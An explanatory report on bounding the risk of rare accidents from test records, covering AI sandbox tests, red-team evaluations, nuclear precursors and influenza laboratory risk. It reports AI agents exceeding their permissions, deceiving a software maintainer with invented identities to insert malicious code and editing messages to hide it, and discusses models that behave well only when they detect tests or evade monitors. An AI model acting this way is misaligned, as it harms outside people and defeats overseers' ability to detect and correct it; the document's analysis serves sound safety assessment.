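The argument applies when testing is the only evidence. Aviation authorities also rely on the design of the plane, inspections of its parts and experience with similar planes. A laboratory with evidence of this kind about a sandbox may need fewer clean runs, provided it can combine the two kinds of evidence without overstating either.

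### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor rarely has enough evidence to justify a complete prior, which would give a probability to every possible range of p. Conservative Bayesian inference estimates risk using only the few beliefs that the assessor can defend, and assumes the worst about everything else.

Suppose a laboratory wants to claim that the chance of a sandbox escape is below 1 in 1,000 per run. After inspecting the design, its assessors are 80% confident that the chance is at most 1 in 100,000. They have no evidence about how that 80% is distributed below 1 in 100,000, or how the other 20% is distributed above it, so infinitely many priors are consistent with their assessment.

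The next step is to find the prior among these that gives the least confidence in the claim after n clean runs. A clean record counts most strongly in favour of the lowest values of p. The least favourable prior therefore makes the good case as bad as possible, with the whole 80% at exactly 1 in 100,000. It also makes the bad case as hard as possible to detect, with the whole 20% just above 1 in 1,000. The confidence after n clean runs is then

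0.8 × 0.99999ⁿ ÷ (0.8 × 0.99999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ).

After 1,000 clean runs this is about 92%, and no other prior that fits the assessors' beliefs gives a lower figure. The number of runs needed to reach 95% depends on how confident the assessors were initially.

| Confidence, before testing, that the risk is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
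| 80% | about 1,570 |
| 50% | about 2,970 |
| 10% | about 5,190 |
| Rule of three, with no prior | about 3,000 |

Good prior evidence can therefore halve the testing needed, while weak evidence can make the method require more testing than the rule of three. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. With 90% prior confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million clean miles are enough to show that it is at least as safe as they are, but with 10% prior confidence, it takes 476 million.

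The 95% here is the probability that the claim is true, given the assessors' beliefs, whereas the 95% in the rule of three is how often the method would give a correct bound.

In this example, no number of clean runs would support a bound below 1 in 100,000, because the assessors expressed no belief about where below that figure the risk lies. An assessor who wants a smaller bound must first defend a stronger prior belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing confidence in that belief on how many similar systems, checked in a similar way, turned out to be as safe as their designers expected. AI laboratories have few such systems, so their prior confidence would often come from expert estimates.

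The least favourable prior also depends on the claim. A prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound on p may not give the lowest probability of an accident-free future series, so an assessor who reuses it to predict that series may be too optimistic.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derived the least favourable prior for predicting a series without failures. In one example, a program must have about a 99% probability of handling its next 46 requests without a failure. With a uniform prior, it must first handle 4,602 requests without a failure. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. With the least favourable prior that has those probabilities, the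 program must first handle 46,861 requests without a failure. Moving the upper boundary to 1 in 50,000 changes this number to 39,294, and moving it to 1 in 100,000 changes it to 40,440.

Most of the confidence that the 4,602 clean requests seemed to provide therefore came from spreading belief evenly within each range. Likewise, if the laboratory with 9,900 clean runs can't defend the whole uniform prior, it may need many times as many runs before it can claim a 99% chance that the next 100 will be clean.

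One failure during testing roughly doubles the number of requests required under the uniform prior, to 9,229 in total. Under the three conservative priors, the total rises to between 52,320 and 62,567. These figures assume that fixing the fault hasn't made the program more reliable. Restarting the count from zero after the fix would discard the evidence that the program was able to fail.

### When more clean tests reduce confidence

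All these calculations assume the runs are independent. A fault shared between runs breaks this assumption and affects both the risk of a series and what can be learned from a record.

In an extreme case, either every run in a series causes an accident or none does. Such a system with an accident risk slightly above 1 in 10,000 would pass any number of tests with a probability of about 0.9999, because every test after the first repeats the same result. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied an assessor who wants to show that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 and gives a 5% probability to the tests being positively correlated to some unknown degree. They calculated the lowest confidence in that bound consistent with the assessor's beliefs. As clean tests accumulated, it first rose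 almost as fast as it would have with independent tests, then levelled off and finally fell towards zero.

The fall occurs because a very long clean record has two possible explanations. The system may have a low failure rate with independent tests, or it may have a higher failure rate with tests that all give the same result. Each additional test makes a clean record less likely under the first explanation, since any system that can fail will eventually do so, but hardly changes its probability under the second. A long enough clean record therefore makes the second explanation much more probable than the first, however little the assessor believed it at the start.

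Only the guaranteed minimum falls towards zero, so an assessor with more detailed beliefs about the correlation could remain confident. The result still gives a laboratory a reason to be suspicious of a perfect record. The tests may all have been too easy, or the software meant to detect accidents may be broken. If a monitor doesn't record connections to one part of the internet, escapes by that route will never appear in its logs, however many runs the laboratory does. Staging a few escapes to check whether the monitor reports them would provide better evidence than thousands more ordinary runs.

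Systems that may have no faults at all are an exception. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers a nuclear reactor's protection system, which may be simple enough to be perfect. If the assessor starts with 70% confidence that it is perfect and gives a 5% probability to positive correlation between test results, the guaranteed confidence levels off at about 93% instead of falling. It can't rise further because a perfect system and one with perfectly correlated results would both keep passing. A computer with no outside connection might qualify for this exception, but a large software sandbox with internet access would not.

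### Clean results in AI evaluations

Kaur applies the arithmetic of accident-free records to red-team evaluations, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful outputs. The harm rate is the share of test prompts that elicit such an output. Kaur compares two possible harm rates, one half the other, and calculates how far a clean result should shift belief towards the lower rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a single prompt without a harmful output is only slightly more likely under the lower rate, but this small difference compounds with each clean prompt. After 138 clean prompts, the odds in favour of the lower rate have doubled.

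| What a clean result achieves | Prompts at a 1 in 100 harm rate | At 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the odds of the lower rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A model with this harm rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Multiplies the odds of the lower rate by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Multiplies the odds of the lower rate by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

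The eight public test sets in the paper contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Most are large enough to show that a model's harm rate is below 1%, but all are far too small to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. A clean benchmark result is therefore useful evidence against common harms but not against a rare catastrophe. For example, after 520 clean prompts, the size of a test set called AdvBench, an evaluator can claim with 95% confidence only that the harm rate is below 1 in 174.

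Even this assumes that the prompts are independent, but test authors often write many versions of the same prompt. If the 520 prompts come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group, the usual approximate correction makes them equivalent to about 274 independent prompts, fewer than the 299 required in the table.

Evaluators can also overcount trials when a person or program adapts each attack to the model's last answer. According to Kaur, a hundred such attempts count as one trial because each depends on those before it. To get a second trial, the evaluator has to start again with a different attacker and carry nothing over.

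A skilled attack may still provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If the attack instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure lowers the odds only to two thirds of what they were. Kaur invented these rates as an illustration, and real ones are hard to get. An evaluator can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by trying the attack on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the results of this test.

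The same check would help with experimental accidents. Before a laboratory counts a run as evidence that its sandbox is secure, it should know whether the run could have exposed a flaw. A thousand accident-free runs in which the agents did arithmetic and never touched the network would not be useful evidence of the sandbox's security.

### Tasks that take several steps

Serious accidents often require an agent to complete several steps, such as finding a password, reaching an outside server and copying itself there. Agents rarely complete all of them, so evaluators sometimes test the steps separately. They set up the computer as if the agent had already completed the earlier steps, and see whether it can complete the next one.

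Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show that the value of a clean result in these tests depends on what the agent keeps when it fails. They use a 2024 record in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed ten times at each of four milestones in a single task. They ask how many tries at individual milestones an agent could make before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

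If each try had an 8.8% chance of success, 40 failures in a row would have a 2.5% chance. With that chance of success at every milestone, an agent would pass all four in a row with probability 0.088⁴, or about 6 in 100,000. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it must pass all four in a row to finish. A streak of four could start at 166 places in 169 attempts, so by the union bound the chance of completing the task is at most 166 × 0.0000602, just under 1%. A computer-assisted calculation that avoids some of the overcounting keeps the bound under 1% for up to 185 attempts.

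If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes at any point in the sequence. The chance of this is about 0.8% for 10 attempts and 1.2% for 11, so the same forty failures support a 1% bound for at most 10 attempts.

Wiping all files, memory and messages after each failure therefore lets the same evidence cover about seventeen times as many attempts. Laboratories may not get this benefit if their agents can communicate, as OpenAI's could in July 2026, because one agent's failure doesn't erase what another has found.

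The calculation also requires that the forty results be independent, that the evaluators fix the number of tests in advance, and that the agent be unable to skip a milestone or reach the goal by another route. The most demanding condition is that the agent's chance of passing a milestone never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the tests provide no evidence for it. It would fail if the agent learned from its failures, or if a prepared starting point were harder to continue from than the one the agent would have reached by itself.

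Multiplying the milestones' separate probabilities also gives the wrong answer when successes at different milestones share a cause. If one flaw in the computer helps the agent past several milestones, the product will be much lower than the agent's real chance of completing the task. Similarly, treating a monitor and a network filter as independent can understate how many escapes get past both.

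### When the next experiment differs from the last

A clean record also has to come from experiments like the ones it is meant to cover. In Kaur's terms, a clean result on one set of inputs places no limit on the harm rate for a different set, unless there is reason to think the two are alike.

In AI development, the experiments keep changing. A laboratory may give the same model better tools, which can turn frequent failure into frequent success, as Barnett and Thiergart's GPT-4 Turbo example showed. Even an accurate record of no accidents with the old tools would then be useless for estimating the risk with the new ones.

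Estimating risk is harder for a new model, since the laboratory will want to keep some of the evidence about the old one. Zhao and colleagues analysed the equivalent problem for self-driving cars. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million clean miles, just enough to show with 95% confidence that it was as safe as human drivers. The company then replaces it with a new version it believes is no worse.

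| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles the new version needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

A 1% doubt about the new version requires more testing, equal to over a quarter of the original miles. At 80% confidence, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did. It needs more, even though the company could have discarded the old record, because the analysis of the old version started with 90% confidence that it was a hundred times safer than human drivers, and the new version gets no such prior of its own.

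A longer record for the old version helps only up to a point. In the least favourable case, the old version is nearly perfect and the new one is too dangerous. Each clean mile by the old version makes this case look more likely relative to the case in which both are dangerous. If the company has any doubt about the new version, enough clean miles by the old one will increase the testing that the new one needs.

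AI laboratories usually build a new model to be more capable than the last, so they could seldom justify 99% confidence that it is no more likely to escape a sandbox, and even 80% would often be too high. When a change only tightens the sandbox, the laboratory has a specific reason to expect the risk of escape to fall. Evidence should therefore transfer more easily between versions of a sandbox than between generations of a model.

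If a model can recognise tests, its clean record may not predict later risk, even if the laboratory changes nothing. When the model behaves well whenever it detects a test, the record shows only how it behaves under detected tests, and more tests of the same kind add almost no information about how it behaves otherwise. This affects the risk of the experiments as well as the risk of releasing the model later. A clean record from obvious tests is poor evidence about realistic ones, because the first convincing test may be the first in which the model behaves as it would in real use.

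### Reusing old logs after a change

Some evidence can remain usable after a change if the laboratory kept good enough logs. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that worked at a command line inside a sandbox. A second model, the monitor, gave each action a risk score, and a gate decided what to do with the action. The original gate allowed every action. The study tried to use records from that gate to predict how often agents would break the sandbox's rules under a stricter one.

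Their method replays each recorded run up to the first action that the new gate would have treated differently. If there is no such action, the recorded result still holds. If the new gate would have ended the run there, only harm before that point counts. The difficult case is a gate that refuses the action and lets the agent try something else, because the log contains no refusals and so no direct evidence of what the agent would do next. For these runs, the researchers restored a saved copy of the sandbox at the moment of refusal and ran the agent from there.

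| Change | Harm rate from the old log alone | With reruns from saved copies | In live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate that ends the run | 3.9% | not used | 3.0% |
| First gate that allows another try | between 24.4% and 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
| Second gate that allows another try | between 10.0% and 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

The researchers had decided beforehand to approve a gate only if, at 95% confidence, harm was at most 25% and the agents completed at least 37% of their tasks. The 7,200 runs in the old log weren't enough to decide on either of the two gates that allowed another try. With the reruns added, the method rejected the first gate and approved the second, as the live runs did. Not counting the runs already in the log, this took about half as many calls to the agent as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably.

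The log's contents mattered as much as its length. If the log included the step at which harm occurred, 300 runs were enough to bound the risk of harm at 6.4% under a gate that ends the run. If it recorded only whether harm occurred, the best available bound was 15.9%, because nobody could tell whether the gate would have ended the run before the harm. Adding more runs without recording the step would not have solved this.

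The method assumes that nothing else has changed and that the agent doesn't react to the change before the gate acts. The second assumption failed when the researchers told the agents about the gate, and the agents abandoned their tasks more often than predicted from the old log. Reusing an old starting point also caused errors. In a test where a second agent took over a first agent's work, starting the second agent in a clean sandbox gave a harm rate of 17.8%, compared with 11.5% in live runs. Starting it from a saved copy of the first agent's work gave about 12%.

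These results are encouraging for common harms, but *AGENT-RISK* doesn't make rare ones much easier to bound. The researchers counted a prediction for the two gates as a success if it came within 1.5 percentage points of the live rate, a margin 150 times a limit of 1 in 10,000. The restored runs would also have to match live ones extremely closely. If a gate interrupts 14% of runs and the limit is 1 in 10,000, a 0.07% difference between restored and live behaviour could hide all of the permitted risk, and no number of reruns would reveal it. The agents in the study also weren't trying to evade oversight, and all came from one family of models.

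The researchers gave the old model and a new one the same inputs from 99 recorded runs. The old model reproduced all of the runs, and the new model reproduced none. The new model's record therefore had to start from zero, although the old log could still supply realistic situations for testing it.

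## Estimating risk when there is no usable record

For the worst harms, a laboratory can't collect a clean record long enough to be of much use. Engineers in other industries also have to estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened. They work from the steps that would lead to such an accident, from expert judgement, or from records of lesser accidents.

### Multiplying the steps towards harm

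An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows it forwards. At each safeguard, the tree splits into one branch where the safeguard works and one where it fails. A fault tree works backwards from a single failure to the faults that could cause it. The analyst adds the faults' probabilities if any one of them would be enough to cause the failure, and multiplies them if they have to occur together. Analysts often combine the two methods, using a fault tree to find the probability of each failure in an event tree.

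Suppose a laboratory wants to know the chance that an agent under test will damage another company's server. It draws an event tree with four steps (all the numbers are invented):

- The agent tries to reach an outside server in 1 run in 100.
- The network filter fails to stop it 1 time in 50. This figure comes from a small fault tree, in which wrong settings open the filter 1 time in 100 and the agent finds a flaw in the filter's software 1 time in 100.
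- The monitor misses the attempt 1 time in 20.
- The server has a weakness that the agent can exploit 1 time in 10.

Multiplying the four probabilities gives a risk of 1 in a million per run. By the union bound, 1,000 such runs carry a risk of at most 1 in 1,000. The method is useful because the laboratory never has to observe anything rarer than 1 in 100. A few hundred trials of each step would give a rough estimate of its probability, whereas testing the whole sequence directly would take millions of runs.

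The multiplication is valid only if each probability takes account of the steps before it. Suppose half of the wrong settings come from one faulty file, which opens the filter and also cuts the monitor off from the network logs. The filter still fails 1 time in 50 overall, and the monitor still misses 1 attempt in 20, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem. But they now fail together about 0.57% of the time instead of 0.1%, which raises the risk per run to 5.7 in a million. A monitor that caught every attempt in its logs would reduce the risk only to 5 in a million, because the faulty file would still cut it off from them.

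An analyst who knows about the file can add it to the tree as a separate step. Trees are less useful for accidents caused by feedback loops, or by unexpected interactions between parts that each work as intended. Chin (2025) recommends other methods for these in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, and also maps several AI catastrophes step by step from hazard to harm. The maps don't include probabilities, but they can still show where a safeguard is missing.

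The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 applied trees to whole power stations. Critics attacked its probabilities, and in 1979 the commission rejected some of its findings, but its ranking of the dangers proved more useful than its numbers. It had concluded that most of the risk came from seemingly minor events rather than the huge failures that regulators had concentrated on, and the accident at Three Mile Island, the same year, began with minor events of this kind.

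### Asking experts for the probabilities

When nobody can measure a step, analysts may ask experts to estimate it. In structured elicitation, the experts answer the same precisely worded questions, give ranges as well as best guesses, and revise their answers after discussion. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the method for power stations. It argues that AI risk models will have to rely on it heavily at first, because many of the harms have no precedent.

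SaferAI described a general procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) and applied it to nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). These models cover criminal misuse of AI, so their results don't apply to laboratory accidents, but a laboratory could use the same procedure with different steps.

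Each risk model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into the network and then gaining administrator privileges. SaferAI first estimated every quantity for attackers without AI. It then asked experts how the quantities would change if the attackers had an AI model that could solve hacking tasks up to a stated difficulty.

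Nine cybersecurity experts answered these questions for one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company. Each gave a best guess, a lower and an upper bound, and their confidence that the true value lay between the bounds. Skilled forecasters then led a discussion of the experts' disagreements, and the experts answered again. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000, so SaferAI tried using language models as estimators for the other scenarios. For the ransomware scenario, the models' probabilities were similar to the experts', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were more conservative.

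The experts' uncertainty grew substantially when the questions moved from the AI systems of late 2025 to hypothetical ones that could solve every task in the two benchmarks. Some of the disagreement arose because experts often interpreted even narrow questions differently. Some experts also doubted that the hacking task they were given as a guide was very relevant to the step they were estimating.

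Uncertainty about each step can compound when the estimates are multiplied. Suppose an accident takes six steps, and the estimate for each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the product will usually be right to within a factor of about five or six. But an expert who underestimates AI at one step may well underestimate it at all six, and the product could then be 64 times too low. SaferAI's models assume that the quantities are independent. Such a calculation can therefore produce too narrow a range, even if every expert's range accurately reflects their uncertainty.

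The alternative is to show the experts the AI system and ask them directly for the total risk. They can then allow for effects that a fixed chain of steps leaves out. For example, if an attack becomes very profitable, more criminals will try it and their victims will spend more on defence, but SaferAI's models hold defences constant. Breaking up the question may also hide disagreement. If experts agree about every step but would disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, which the organisers settled when they designed the model.

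SaferAI's modellers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts asked a direct question each imagine a different scenario. They cite studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which breaking up a question improved the answers, though they are unsure whether the improvement holds when a model multiplies the answers together. A laboratory can also use an itemised estimate, unlike a single total, to see which safeguard to improve. Nobody has yet checked SaferAI's models against real incidents, so the evidence doesn't favour either approach. A laboratory could use both. If multiplying the probabilities of the steps gave 1 in a million and the same experts directly estimated 1 in 10,000, the laboratory would have a good reason to look for a missing step or a common cause before counting the lower figure against its risk budget.

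### Near misses at nuclear power stations

Since 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme has used frequent equipment failures at power reactors to learn about rare meltdowns. Its analysts search reports from American power stations for events that went part of the way towards damaging a reactor core. For each event, they calculate a conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage given what had already gone wrong.

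The calculation uses a computer model of the station, built from event trees and fault trees. The analysts set the chance of failure to 1 for the equipment that failed and leave the rest at its usual chance. Suppose a storm cuts a station off from the grid and one of its two emergency generators doesn't start. If the second generator has a 1 in 50 chance of failing, and the staff then have a 1 in 20 chance of not restoring power in time, the conditional probability is 1 in 1,000 (these numbers are invented too). If bad fuel stopped the first generator, the second may contain the same fuel, so the analysts also raise its chance of failing.

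The commission calls an event a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. Some precursors are faults that go undiscovered for a time without starting an accident. For these, the analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining, which held. The commission estimated the added chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

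Precursors can also give a rough accident rate. If 100 reactors running for a year produced ten precursors, each with a 1 in 10,000 conditional probability of core damage, the expected number of core-damage accidents would be 0.001, or 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year. This estimate can be made even if no accident has occurred, but it is only as good as the model that supplied the conditional probabilities.

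### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published figures that could serve as the first half of such a calculation. *Incident Report* (2026) describes AISI's July tests of seven models, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

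Ten runs out of 122 is a rate of 8.2%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 4.0% to 14.6%. If the true rate were 4.0%, the chance of ten or more such runs would be 2.5%, and if it were 14.6%, the chance of ten or fewer would be 2.5%.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 15% |
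| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

The overall rate is therefore an average over very different models, and a laboratory that tested only Mythos 5 should expect a higher rate. The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the runs as independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left. If the 122 runs provided only as much information as 61 independent runs with the same rate, the overall interval would widen to about 2.7% to 18%.

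Even a perfect estimate of this rate would apply only to AISI's test conditions. AISI had allowed internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended rules, although some agents with correct instructions also overstepped them. The runs had no purpose-built monitor. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security system detected traffic leaving through Tor, a network that hides where data comes from. AISI writes that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

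The chance that an unsanctioned action escalates to a catastrophe is even harder to estimate. The risk of a catastrophe by this route is that chance multiplied by the rate of unsanctioned actions, which is 8.2% per run. If 1 in 10 escalated, the risk would be about 1 in 120 per run, and if 1 in a million did, it would be about 1 in 12 million. The chance of escalation is far more uncertain than the 8.2% rate, and repeating the same test would mostly improve the estimate of the rate.

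By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the absence of harm in these ten runs rules out only a chance of harm, of any severity, above about 26% per affected run. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets its conditional probabilities from a model of the equipment that remained in working order. In AISI's most serious case, the remaining protection was largely one maintainer's judgement, and AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. An evaluator could partly measure how reliable such judgement is, for instance by sending harmless imitations of the malicious code to consenting maintainers and counting how many approved them. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, the evaluator would also need to know how many people would install the code and how much damage it could then do.

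A fault tree that began with an escape from the sandbox would have missed these events, because none of the agents broke out. They used the internet access that AISI had given them and tried to deceive people. Precursors can thus reveal a path that nobody had put in the tree, and this benefit doesn't depend on any conditional probability.

Unsanctioned actions are common enough that a few dozen runs can show whether a repair has worked. AISI is adding tighter network controls and live monitoring. If it repeated the same mixture of tests, about 35 independent runs without an unsanctioned action would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen below 8.2%. Showing that a 1 in a million risk had fallen would take about 3 million runs without an incident.

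### Two estimates for influenza research

Virus laboratories report when their workers catch the germs they study, so an assessor can at least count these precursors to a pandemic. Yet two risk estimates based on the same American infection data differ by a factor of tens of millions.

The dispute began in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch influenza much as people do. The teams wanted to learn which mutations might make the virus a danger to people, and critics feared that an infected worker could start a pandemic. In October 2014, the American government paused new funding for such experiments.

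Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause with an illustrative calculation. High-security American laboratories working with dangerous germs had reported four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Estimates from various models of the chance that one infection with a transmissible influenza virus would spread widely ranged from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gave a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. They assumed a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. These inputs give about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths, although the article originally gave 2 million to 1.4 billion.

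Fouchier replied in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. Using the same infection reports, he calculated that his own ten-worker laboratory would cause an infection that spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. The next table breaks down the difference by step. A factor of 10 means that the step made his estimate ten times lower than theirs.

| Step in the calculation | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Factor |
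|---|---|---|---|
| Infections counted | 4, from all germs | Fewer than 1, as none involved a virus | 4 |
| People per laboratory | About 34, the average in the data | 10 | 3.4 |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | No adjustment | Infections 10 times rarer | 10 |
| Vaccinated staff | No adjustment | 65% fewer infections | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | No adjustment | 80% fewer infections | 5 |
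| Less virus given off by protected staff | No adjustment | Spread 100 times less likely | 100 |
| Quarantine | No adjustment | Spread 100 times less likely | 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | No adjustment | Spread half as likely | 2 |
| All steps together | | | About 40 million |

Fouchier had clinical data for the effects of vaccines and drugs on infection. He assumed the factor of 10 for his laboratory's precautions, and wrote that nobody knew the true figure. The two factors of 100 and the factor of 2 were also judgements, although he gave reasons for them, such as that an adult normally has roughly 100 contacts in five days. Without these four factors, the two estimates would differ by a factor of about 200 instead of 40 million.

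Some of his points are sound. Lipsitch and Inglesby had themselves listed vaccination and stricter facilities among the reasons their estimate might be too high. An average across American laboratories may be a poor guide to the risk at a laboratory with sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) undermine much of Fouchier's multiplication in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*. They pointed out that no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is consistent with a rate anywhere from zero to 3 in 2,044. The top of that range is 0.15%, not far below their original 0.2%. They also argued that the 0.2% already reflected vaccines and prompt treatment for many of the germs, so Fouchier had counted some of the same protection twice. Based on clinical data, they thought vaccines and drugs might cut the spread of virus by a factor of 5 to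 8, and only if someone noticed the infection in time.

They also identified a common cause that could make sealed cabinets, vaccination, drugs and quarantine all fail together. In three recent incidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory believing it was harmless, so the people who received it had no reason to take special precautions. If only 1% of infections happened this way (an invented figure), Fouchier's own infection rate before precautions and the original 5% to 60% chance of spread would imply that the laboratory causes an outbreak about once in 1 million to 14 million years. That is still very rare, but it is nearly 30,000 times as often as Fouchier calculated, however well the precautions work inside the building.

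The choice of data matters almost as much as the adjustments. Lipsitch and Inglesby also cited data from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, whose laboratories had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. Fouchier's source gives four infections in 70,000 worker-years, a rate about 165 times lower. The 70,000 figure includes everyone with permission to enter the laboratories, even people who seldom do, while the institute counted hours actually worked.

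The record also cannot show how easily an infection would spread. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, a 2013 study, notes that none of the 11 infections that American laboratories reported between 2004 and 2010 passed to anyone else. None of the 11 involved a virus, and even if they had been independent trials with influenza, they would rule out only a chance of spread above about 24%.

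### What the American assessment concluded

Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted someone without a stake in the result to direct a fuller assessment, and the National Institutes of Health hired a consulting company, Gryphon Scientific. Gryphon measured how much the risk changes when a laboratory works with an altered virus instead of a natural one, and did not choose between the two estimates. Casagrande (2016) explains in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* that too much information was missing for a reliable absolute figure, including some that researchers could have collected, such as how often laboratory staff make particular mistakes.

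The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity used the assessment in its report to the government. NSABB (2016) concluded that only a small subset of these experiments carried risks serious enough to need additional oversight. The government lifted the funding pause in December 2017 and began to review the most worrying proposals one by one.

A relative estimate suits that kind of review because it can identify the experiments that add the most danger, but it can't show whether a series stays within an aggregate limit. An experiment ten times as risky as a standard one might use up a thousandth of a risk budget or all of it, depending on the risk of the standard one. AI developers would have the same difficulty if they compared each new test with a familiar one whose risk nobody had established.

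Other researchers have drawn absolute figures from Gryphon's work anyway. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) uses it to put the chance that an accident in this research in the United States would cause a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% per year. The upper figure matches Lipsitch and Inglesby's, but theirs is for a single laboratory and this one is for a whole country, so the two estimates agree less than they seem to.

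The number of laboratories matters more as the years add up. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, published in 2026, reports that 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals as of 2017. Over ten years, their work would amount to 140 laboratory-years. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, the union bound puts the chance of a pandemic in that decade at no more than 1.4% to 14%. If every laboratory were as safe as Fouchier believed his to be, the chance would be below 1 in 200 million. If the limit for all the laboratories combined were 1% per decade, a regulator who accepted Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures would have to close some of them or make them safer, while one who accepted Fouchier's could allow a million times as many.

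## Worst-case bounds and the chance that the argument is wrong

The two influenza estimates differ so much because each depends on probabilities that nobody could measure. An assessor can sometimes avoid estimating such a number by using the most unfavourable value that the evidence allows. This gives a worst-case bound, which is a ceiling on either the harm or its probability. If the risk is acceptable even at that bound, the assessor doesn't need to know the true value.

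Suppose an agent under test can spend money from a prepaid card with $500 on it. It usually wastes about $5 per run, so $5 is the likely-case estimate of the loss. The worst-case bound is $500, because the agent can't spend more than the card holds. In a malfunction scenario, the protection behind the bound fails, such as when the bank lets the agent overdraw the card. The assessors then have to work out how much the agent could spend, however unlikely the bank's mistake is.

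Safety analysts similarly use the maximum hypothetical accident at a research reactor to set a ceiling on harm. Physicists who feared that an experiment might end life on Earth had to bound the probability instead, because that harm would be intolerable.

### Igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, physicists designing the atomic bomb worried that it might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The fusion would release more heat, which might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller argued against this possibility in a 1946 report, which stayed classified until 1973, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

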